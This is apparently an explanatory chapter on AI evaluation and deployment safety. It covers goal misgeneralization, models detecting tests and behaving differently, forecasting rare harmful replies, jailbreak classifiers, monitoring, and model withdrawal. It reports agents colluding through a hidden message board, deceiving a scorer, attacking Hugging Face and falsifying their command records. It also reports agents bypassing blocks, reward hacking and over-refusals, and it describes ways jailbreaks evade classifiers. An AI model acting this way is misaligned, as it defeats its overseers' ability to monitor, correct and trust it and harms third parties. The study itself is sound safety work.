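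The drop is smaller in the second office but harder to predict. An evaluator who knows the mix of emails in the first office can calculate the 80% from the old test results, but finding the 88.5% requires new labels because the old ones are wrong for the second office. The same problem arises with a language model when the correct answer to a question, such as who holds a public office, changes after training ends.

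*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) tested eight models on AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, using 13 automatic alterations that changed the text of the problems but not the mathematics. The leading models mostly handled the alterations well, except that Claude refused many of the altered prompts. A refusal lowers the score as a wrong answer does, but is easier for a user to notice. Open-weight reasoning models did much worse, and their accuracy fell by up to 54% on average and by up to 100% on some alterations.

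A small edit to a familiar question can change the right response. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) turned 100 grade-school mathematics problems into 4,473 tests, some of which had no valid answer. The four models, all older or small, reliably declined questions that left out essential information or cited made-up evidence, but did not reliably decline those based on an impossible premise.

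Developers can narrow the gap by building tests from real use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation based on 54,218 tasks that employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. OpenAI removed the last turn of each conversation and had Astra write a new one, while another language model imitated the tools. Astra's turns received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A judge model asked to pick the real conversation from a pair chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The inputs came only from OpenAI's own staff, and OpenAI warns that outside customers' use differs.

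### Learning a different rule

A model can do well on every training example and still have learned the wrong rule. Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the standard demonstration in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level.

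Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward on every training level, so the reward did not favour either, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them to pursue something other than the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues consider it potentially more dangerous than an ordinary loss of ability, such as when an agent gets stuck at the first obstacle, because a capable system pursuing the wrong goal can do more damage than an incompetent one can do by accident.

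An observer has to infer the learned goal from behaviour, and several goals may fit. The CoinRun agent might have been heading for the tall wall at the end of the level, so the researchers ran further experiments, which suggested that its goal was to go right. In another test, they rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line in a maze and then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Neither choice is a mistake under the training reward, because the target in training was always both yellow and a line.

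When Langosco and colleagues made training more varied by placing the coin randomly in just 2% of levels, the agent became much better at pursuing it elsewhere.

Language models can show goal misgeneralization, in which a model learns a goal other than the intended one. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), a model was trained on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always A. It learned to choose answers by position rather than content, and this behaviour carried over to kinds of question that were not in the training data. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) links goal misgeneralization to a broader effect called emergent misalignment, in which further training on a narrow subject, such as harmful advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated ones.

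Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built a model in which they could observe this. They put a label, either A or B, in front of easy science questions. They first trained a small open model, Gemma 3 1B, to imitate two characters. "Alice" answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and "Bob" does the reverse. The model then responded as each character about half the time.

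Reinforcement learning then rewarded correct answers on questions with label A only. Accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on those questions but fell from 40% to zero on the same questions with label B.

A simplified version of the mathematics explains the fall. Let w be the probability that the model responds as a given character, r that character's average reward, and r̄ the average over both. Each training step changes the logit that determines w in proportion to

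w × (r − r̄)

If Alice receives a reward of 0.6 on label A, Bob receives 0, and each has a probability of 0.5, then the mean reward r̄ is 0.3. Alice's logit rises in proportion to 0.15, and Bob's falls by the same amount. This continues until the model almost always responds as Alice, who refuses questions with label B. The model can still answer those questions, but training never rewarded it for doing so.

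Barzdukas and colleagues planted these habits deliberately, so the experiment shows that such failures are possible but not how common they are. The effect recurred in three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. In a version that labelled tasks by year, training on tasks from 2025 left the model underperforming on tasks from 2026 and 2027, and further training on 2026 tasks did not improve its performance on 2027 tasks. A developer who kept training such a model on each year's tasks would therefore still see it underperform on the next year's.

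### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. If a model has this ability and behaves better in tests, the tests will make it look safer than it is. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of cases that it takes for tests and in 10% of all others. It recognises 80% of tests, and it mistakes 10% of real requests for tests. The evaluators then see a misbehaviour rate of

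(0.8 × 2%) + (0.2 × 10%) = 3.6%

while the rate in use is

(0.1 × 2%) + (0.9 × 10%) = 9.2%

Researchers can measure how well a model distinguishes tests from real conversations by asking it directly. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 records of tests and real conversations and asked which were tests. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family.

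These scores depend partly on which model wrote the conversations. Every judge model, whichever company made it, rated conversations written by Claude models as more like real use, and differences between the writing models explained about 11% of the variation in ratings. The scores are also something like an upper limit on how often models recognise tests in practice, because a model that can identify a test when asked directly may not do so unprompted.

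Researchers can also measure evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test, by counting how often the model mentions this in its written reasoning. The count gives a lower limit, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI reported that evaluation awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. According to *EvalDetectBench*, Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported a rise from 20% to 80% during training. Chinese models began to show it later. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that they went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within months.

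The rate also depends on the test. In the simulation of employees' coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%. In Apollo's tests for deception and sabotage, Astra's rate was 41.1% at one high level of reasoning effort, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5, and rose to 50.6% at the maximum level. Apollo found little misbehaviour by Astra in most runs of one test, with false data labels in 17 of 10,000. But it concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment, because awareness was so common and Apollo had only three days for testing.

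A model's awareness that it is being tested matters for safety only if it changes what the model does. Anthropic tested this in Claude Opus 4.6 by suppressing an internal activity pattern associated with recognising tests. It reports a moderate increase in misaligned behaviour in a passage of the system card quoted in *igor ivanov s shortform*. Suppressing random patterns had much less effect, so the increase was probably not just a result of disturbing the model.

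A cruder experiment gave a larger effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that offered a tempting way to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. Adding one line describing the environment as part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour reduced the rate to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

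OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in similar situations in real use. The test measured whether an agent stops when it meets a warning or restriction. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

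The models' beliefs about the test's purpose seem to explain much of this. Infobae reports that they respected the warning in 61.3% of attempts in which their reasoning identified the right purpose. The figure was 22.8% when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, presumably because they took the warning for such an instruction. Hsu and Arnesen also varied what they told the agent. Telling it only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but naming the right or wrong purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions. The line given to Fable 5.2 also hinted at a purpose, which may be why it worked.

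The assumption that models behave the same way in tests as in use is therefore the hardest of the three to defend for current models. The measured rate can be too high or too low, so an evaluator cannot correct it simply by adding a safety margin. Realistic tests help, but OpenAI has warned, according to Infobae, that an environment that seems real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

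### Fixed weights and long contexts

A model with frozen weights does not learn from the mistakes it makes in use. If it misreads a certain kind of invoice, it will tend to keep misreading that kind, for every customer, until somebody changes the model or its instructions. The advantage is that customers cannot retrain it, by accident or on purpose, so each new conversation starts with the weights that the evaluators tested.

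A model's behaviour can drift within a conversation because in-context learning lets earlier text influence later replies. Some of that text is the model's own, so exposure bias can add to the effect. Instructions given at the start may also lose influence as the context grows. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites declining attention to them as one proposed cause of drift. Real attention is far from equal across tokens, but if it were equal, a 200-token instruction would get 20% of the attention in a context of 1,000 tokens and 1% in a context of 20,000.

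*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes an early measurement of drift in which copies of Llama 2 70B talked to each other. Within eight rounds, their behaviour had drifted significantly from their instructions. The paper also cites newer work that found drift especially in conversations with vulnerable users, for whom a departure from tested behaviour could matter most.

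To look for drift in coding agents, *ContextEcho* (2026) took 57 long sessions from Claude Code and Codex, saved the context at different points, and questioned a model as if it had just reached each point. Because the weights are fixed, a consistent change in the answers must come from the accumulated context. The paper found that even leading models could move away from their usual manner as assistants, both in one representative session used to compare 23 models and across the wider collection. A change in manner does not necessarily make an agent less safe, but a safety test made up of single prompts would not detect changes in either manner or safety that develop over a long session.

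Long contexts can also reduce accuracy. When *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* gave open-weight models several unrelated mathematics problems in one prompt, the models did worse on the later problems.

Drift can level off over a long conversation. *Drift No More?* (2025) measured how far models' replies moved from a reference model's over many turns, and found that the difference tended to stabilize. Reminders of the original instructions lowered the level at which it stabilized, so a harness can counteract some drift by repeating them. An evaluator can also start tests from long, realistic contexts instead of empty ones.

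### How far broad training helps

Models handle many requests that nobody anticipated. One explanation is that an unanticipated request can be a familiar kind of request with new details. A particular customer's lease may not have been in the training data, but a model trained on thousands of contracts needs few new skills to process it. More varied training makes more inputs familiar in this way, and varied tests can check whether the skills carry over.

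Evidence from games and language tasks suggests that broad training can produce abilities that work in new settings. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a CoinRun replication in which an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find them throughout the level. In language studies cited in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (2026), specialised models that beat general ones on familiar examples lost their lead on unfamiliar ones. Astra also succeeded at ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games.

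An agent can be capable without having the intended goals, as the CoinRun agent showed, but there is also some evidence about how goals hold up in new situations. After Astra had finished training, OpenAI wrote two tests of whether an agent respects restrictions, so Astra could not have trained on them. In the first, an automatic reviewer had just blocked an action, and GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs and Astra in none. In the second, the agent met a warning or an access restriction, and Sol tried to get around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. A third test gave agents very hard hacking problems with a forbidden shortcut within reach. Sol tried the shortcut 55.4% of the time and Astra never did, although OpenAI says it had built no training tasks around such shortcuts. Astra's training did penalise cheating on other tasks, and the effect seems to have carried over.

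Evaluation awareness and the choice of what to vary both weaken these results. In CoinRun, the researchers knew the coin's position was the problem and could randomise it. Nobody has a complete list of the accidental regularities in a language model's training data, and some cannot be varied. For example, a developer cannot train on next year's documents. A model that had learned to treat dates the way Barzdukas and colleagues' model did would therefore pass every test available today.

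Astra's system card describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. When the rules did not mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise, such as open-source software projects, in 60 of 499 runs. When the rules more explicitly ruled out internet use, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, and AISI does not yet know how much this influenced its actions. Taken at face value, the results suggest that Astra had learned to respect a stated boundary much better than to infer an unstated one. A customer can state the boundary in one sentence, but only if they have foreseen the problem.

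## Risks and safeguards when a model runs at scale

Testing misses some failures only because they are rare. If a model gives a dangerous reply to one request in a million, 10,000 tests have about a 1% chance of producing even one such reply. ChatGPT received about a billion messages a day in December 2024. At that volume, this model would give 1,000 dangerous replies a day on average.

A test that finds no failures is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. If 10,000 independent tests find no failure, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000, which still allows up to 300,000 failures in a billion requests. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure, and a person or program has to judge every reply. An automatic judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 would raise about 300 false alarms.

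Some failures do far more harm than others. A stray character in a thousand replies is a nuisance, but a single set of working instructions for a chemical weapon could lead to many deaths.

### Forecasting failures from small samples

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, propose a way to estimate such risks from a few hundred or a few thousand queries. They estimate each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to it will show the behaviour in question, whereas an ordinary test records only whether a reply was harmful. Two queries that were both refused might have elicitation probabilities of one in a hundred and one in a billion, and the first is much more worrying. An evaluator can estimate the probability by sampling many replies to the same query. To calculate the probability of one particular harmful text, a single forward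 pass is enough, because it gives the probability of every token in that text.

Much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so the method forecasts how the highest probability grows with the number of queries. If p is the highest probability among n queries, the forecast assumes that

−log p = C × n^(−k)

where C and k are constants that the evaluator estimates from the ten highest probabilities in the test. Each time the number of queries grows tenfold, −log p shrinks by the same factor. Suppose that the highest probability is typically 10⁻⁶ among 100 queries and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and the forecast continues the pattern:

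| Queries | Highest probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ (from the test) |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ (from the test) |
| 10,000 | 10^(−2.67), or 0.2% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 10^(−1.78), or 1.7% (forecast) |

An evaluator who saw only refusals in the test would then expect a much larger set of queries to include one that produces the harmful reply in about 1 of 60 attempts.

To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and tested them on Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of sample sizes, the average error was 1.7 powers of ten (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 (a factor of about 250) for a simpler statistical method. Underestimates, the more dangerous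 error, made up 34% of the new method's forecasts and 72% of the simpler method's.

In a second experiment, which involved no attackers, the researchers gave a model 100,000 different system prompts, such as instructions to act as a sales or medical assistant. They asked it multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power or avoid being shut down. Forecasts of the highest probability of choosing that option were off by an average of five percentage points.

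Jones and colleagues also found that the overall risk of a harmful reply can be high even when no single query is likely to produce one. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful reply, the chance of getting at least one is 63%.

The forecasts have not yet been tested under the conditions that developers care about most. They covered at most about a thousand times as many queries as the test, because checking them against a billion would have cost too much. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend further with only slightly more extrapolation, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold increase, and most of their experiments covered a tenfold or hundredfold increase. Each forecast depends on ten queries, so a different sample can change it considerably. The method also assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution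 as those in use. That assumption fails if attackers adapt to the model or if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

### How many copies a training cluster can run

A developer that has just finished training a model already has the hardware to run a great many copies of it. By the 6N rule, a cluster that trains a model on D tokens in T seconds performs 6ND/T FLOPs per second. If it did arithmetic at the same rate during inference, then by the 2N rule it could generate

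(6ND / T) / 2N = 3D / T tokens per second

The size of the model cancels out. DeepSeek pre-trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens. Assume, purely for illustration, that this took 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds:

3 × 33 trillion / 7.8 million = 12.7 million tokens per second

At 50 tokens per second each, that is about 250,000 streams of text at once.

The real number would be lower, because decode rarely keeps a chip's arithmetic units as busy as training does, and every stream needs memory for its own cache. DeepSeek's figures for the earlier V3 model suggest how much lower. At $2 per GPU-hour, the training cost of $5.576 million covered about 2.8 million GPU-hours, so each eight-GPU server processed about 11,800 training tokens per second. Three times that is 35,400, but DeepSeek's servers generated only 14,800 tokens per second in decode, or 42% as many. The same ratio would reduce the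 250,000 streams to a little over 100,000. DeepSeek's users also received fewer than half of the 50 tokens per second assumed here, and faster replies would reduce the number of streams further. However, agents spend some of their time waiting for tools, so a cluster can run more agents than streams.

Copies of a model have the same weights, so they tend to fail on the same inputs, whereas a workforce of 100,000 people would make many different mistakes. This limits how well the copies can check each other. Two reviewers who each miss 10% of errors will together miss 1% if they are independent, but may miss nearly 10% if they are copies of one model and tend to miss the same errors.

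Copies of a model share its faults, so they can also fail at the same time. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 1% chance of deleting the wrong files on a given day. If the chances are independent, about ten agents do it every day and the operator soon notices. If all 1,000 instead react the same way to an unusual event that has a 1% chance of happening each day, such as a faulty software update, there are no deletions on most days and 1,000 on the day it happens. Both cases average ten deletions a day. Random sampling makes the copies vary somewhat, but if the model is almost certain not to choose the safe action, nearly every copy will still fail. However, the developer can repair every copy it controls with one correction to the weights or instructions.

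### When agents find each other

These calculations treat each run as separate, but agents can influence one another. The clearest case so far is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened from the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts.

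On July 8, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. Each agent had to use a particular flaw to break into a target program and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation. Some tasks were accidentally impossible because the flaw did not allow a break-in, and agents given these tasks started looking for ways to cheat. They noticed traces of other agents in a package repository, a shared service from which they all installed software. One agent set up a message board by creating directories in the repository's cache. More than 50 agents were using it within a few hours. By July 13, about 1,200 had sent over 70,000 messages and files.

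The agents soon worked out how to compute the flag for any task. They did not rely on this because they wrongly assumed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. So they looked for a general way to deceive the scorer, and one agent handed out hundreds of assignments. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. It began on July 11 and involved about 700 agents. METR concludes that the attack's main aim was apparently to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal answers.

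Only a small share of the agents joined the board, at most 6% if OpenAI launched at least 20,000. But one agent was enough to start it, and the others only had to find it. If one agent in 10,000 would start such a board under these conditions, a trial with ten agents would almost certainly miss the problem, while a run of 30,000 would have a 95% chance of including at least one agent that did. One agent's unusual action thus affected hundreds of others, whereas a rare bad reply to one chatbot user normally doesn't affect anyone else's conversation.

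According to METR, the agents also achieved things together that none could have achieved alone, often because some ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk to get information for the group. Evaluating one agent at a time would not measure this ability, so it can miss what a large group will do. This was a single incident in a hacking test, so it does not show how often agents would organise in this way in ordinary use.

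The scale also made the investigation difficult. METR's investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, and their data was missing a small part of the communication. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had falsified the record of some of its commands.

### Classifiers on prompts and replies

A provider can add safeguards around a model without retraining it. One is a classifier, a separate program that screens the model's inputs and outputs and blocks whatever it classifies as harmful. It is mainly meant to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past the model's trained refusals.

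Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system with one classifier for prompts and another for replies. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples that Claude generated from a written list of allowed and forbidden content. The classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 artificial jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4% and increased computation by 23.7%. They also raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, but the sample was too small for that rise to be statistically significant.

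Attackers then exploited the separation between the two classifiers. They could hide pieces of a forbidden question throughout a long, harmless-looking prompt, or have the model reply in code words that mean nothing without the prompt. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, responded with an "exchange" classifier that reads the reply together with the prompt. It was harder to fool but took 50% more computation than the earlier pair.

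Splitting the screening into two stages reduced the compute it needed. A classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, which works like a spam filter except that its inputs are numbers the guarded model has already computed during its forward pass. By the paper's estimate, a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 FLOPs per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier takes about 8 billion FLOPs per token. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage.

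| System | Added computation, first system = 100 | Serious jailbreaks found per million attempts | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

If the first system adds 23.7% to the cost of inference, the last adds about 0.8%, consistent with the roughly 1% reported in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

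The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic describes the final system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop, measured from the 0.38% in the first study. Measured from the 0.073% in the table, the drop is about a third, and the two systems in between refused less often than the final one.

The jailbreak rates are based on very few cases. Testers found 13 serious jailbreaks in 695,000 attempts on the first system and one in 198,000 on the last. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce an average of 3.7 jailbreaks, with about a 12% chance of producing one or none. The testers' questions and rewards also changed between rounds. The evidence for the much lower cost is therefore stronger than the evidence that the last system is more robust than the first.

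A low refusal rate depends partly on the classifiers covering a narrow subject. Those in the table covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that also covered hacking, most of biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model by distillation. It said at launch that these classifiers were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, and that the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 then answered instead. Anthropic had set them to block many probably harmless requests so that someone who got slightly past the boundary would still not reach dangerous material.

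Anthropic later relaxed these settings. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer biology-related switches to a weaker model, and its *Made with Fable 5.1* reports about 60% fewer interventions by the hacking safeguards per Claude Code session. Part of the second reduction came from a policy change that allows the newer model to search for software flaws, so not all of the 60% is due to more accurate classifiers.

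Such switches also complicate testing. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself on one agent benchmark, while the pass rate on tasks diverted to Opus 4.8 was 17.6%. The combined score was 22.0%, which implies that about 15% of tasks went to Opus 4.8, the weaker model. Testing without the classifiers would measure a system the public cannot use, but that score is the one needed to judge what an attacker could do after getting past them.

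### Monitoring, records and limits

Classifiers of this kind screen mainly for misuse by people. To catch an agent that goes beyond its instructions, a provider can have another model read the agent's actions and chain of thought. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that the company does this for all of GPT-6 Astra's tool-using work for outside customers, at a "significant compute cost", but gives no figure. By the 2N rule, a monitor with a tenth as many active parameters as the agent would add about 10% to the arithmetic if it read every token once. It could add less than 10% to the running time, because it can process finished text in parallel, as in prefill.

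This kind of monitoring depends on written reasoning that reflects what the agent is doing. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Monitoring also depends on accurate records of the agent's actions, and the falsified commands in the Hugging Face case show that a provider cannot assume its records are accurate.

Some attacks are visible only across many requests, each of which looks harmless. To look for these attacks, Anthropic introduced a rule with Fable 5 to keep all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days. Stored conversations add a privacy risk beyond what response times and encrypted traffic can reveal. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic began letting eligible business customers use the model without this storage until a system for keeping the records on the customer's own cloud infrastructure is ready.

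Limits on use reduce the harm that a fault can do before somebody fixes it. The expected number of failures is

requests per hour × failure rate × hours until the fix

A model that handles a billion requests a day and fails on one in a million will fail about 42 times an hour, or about 1,000 times if the provider takes a day to notice and respond. If the provider first releases the model to users who account for 1% of the traffic, about ten failures will occur in that day, which may be enough to reveal the problem. A fault with no visible sign, such as a correct-looking answer that helps a criminal, will continue for longer, even in a limited release.

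Providers can also restrict who uses a model and where it runs. Anthropic offers Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, only to approved organisations. In August 2026, OpenAI kept many of its own Astra training and evaluation jobs paused until they met stricter security requirements.

### Withdrawing a model

The last resort is to switch the model off. On June 12, 2026, three days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The government had learned of a report in which researchers at Amazon got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software flaws. Anthropic's tests found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws.

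Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless programming requests. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and general access to Fable 5 returned the next day. For almost three weeks, customers who had done nothing wrong could not use the model. But the same central control allowed Anthropic to stop every copy that served the public and to bring the model back with a new safeguard for all users.

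A developer that releases a model's weights gives up that control. Anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own hardware, without the developer's classifiers, monitoring, logs or usage limits. They can also train it further to weaken its refusals. The developer can publish a corrected version and take down the old files, but it cannot delete or update other people's copies. Even hosted copies are hard to withdraw, because every company selling access would have to agree, and at least 21 have sold access to Kimi K3.

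A rare failure in a hosted model can be fixed within hours, but people may be able to exploit the same failure in released weights for as long as anyone keeps a copy. Testing before release therefore matters more for open models, although the rarest failures are hardest to find at that stage. The developer also cannot observe private use of released weights, so it may never learn that a failure has occurred.

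The lack of central control over released weights also has advantages. No company or government can take the model away from people who already have it, and no provider can change it without their knowledge. Users can keep their data on their own machines, and researchers can rerun a test on exactly the same weights years later. Hardware still limits who can run the largest models. A private user with one GPU could not serve DeepSeek-V4-Pro at a useful speed, let alone run 100,000 copies.

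Hosting a model does not guarantee lasting control over it either. Somebody could steal the weights, or train another model on the hosted model's replies, which is called distillation. Anthropic says it blocks suspected distillation because whoever copies a model's abilities this way could release the result without safeguards.
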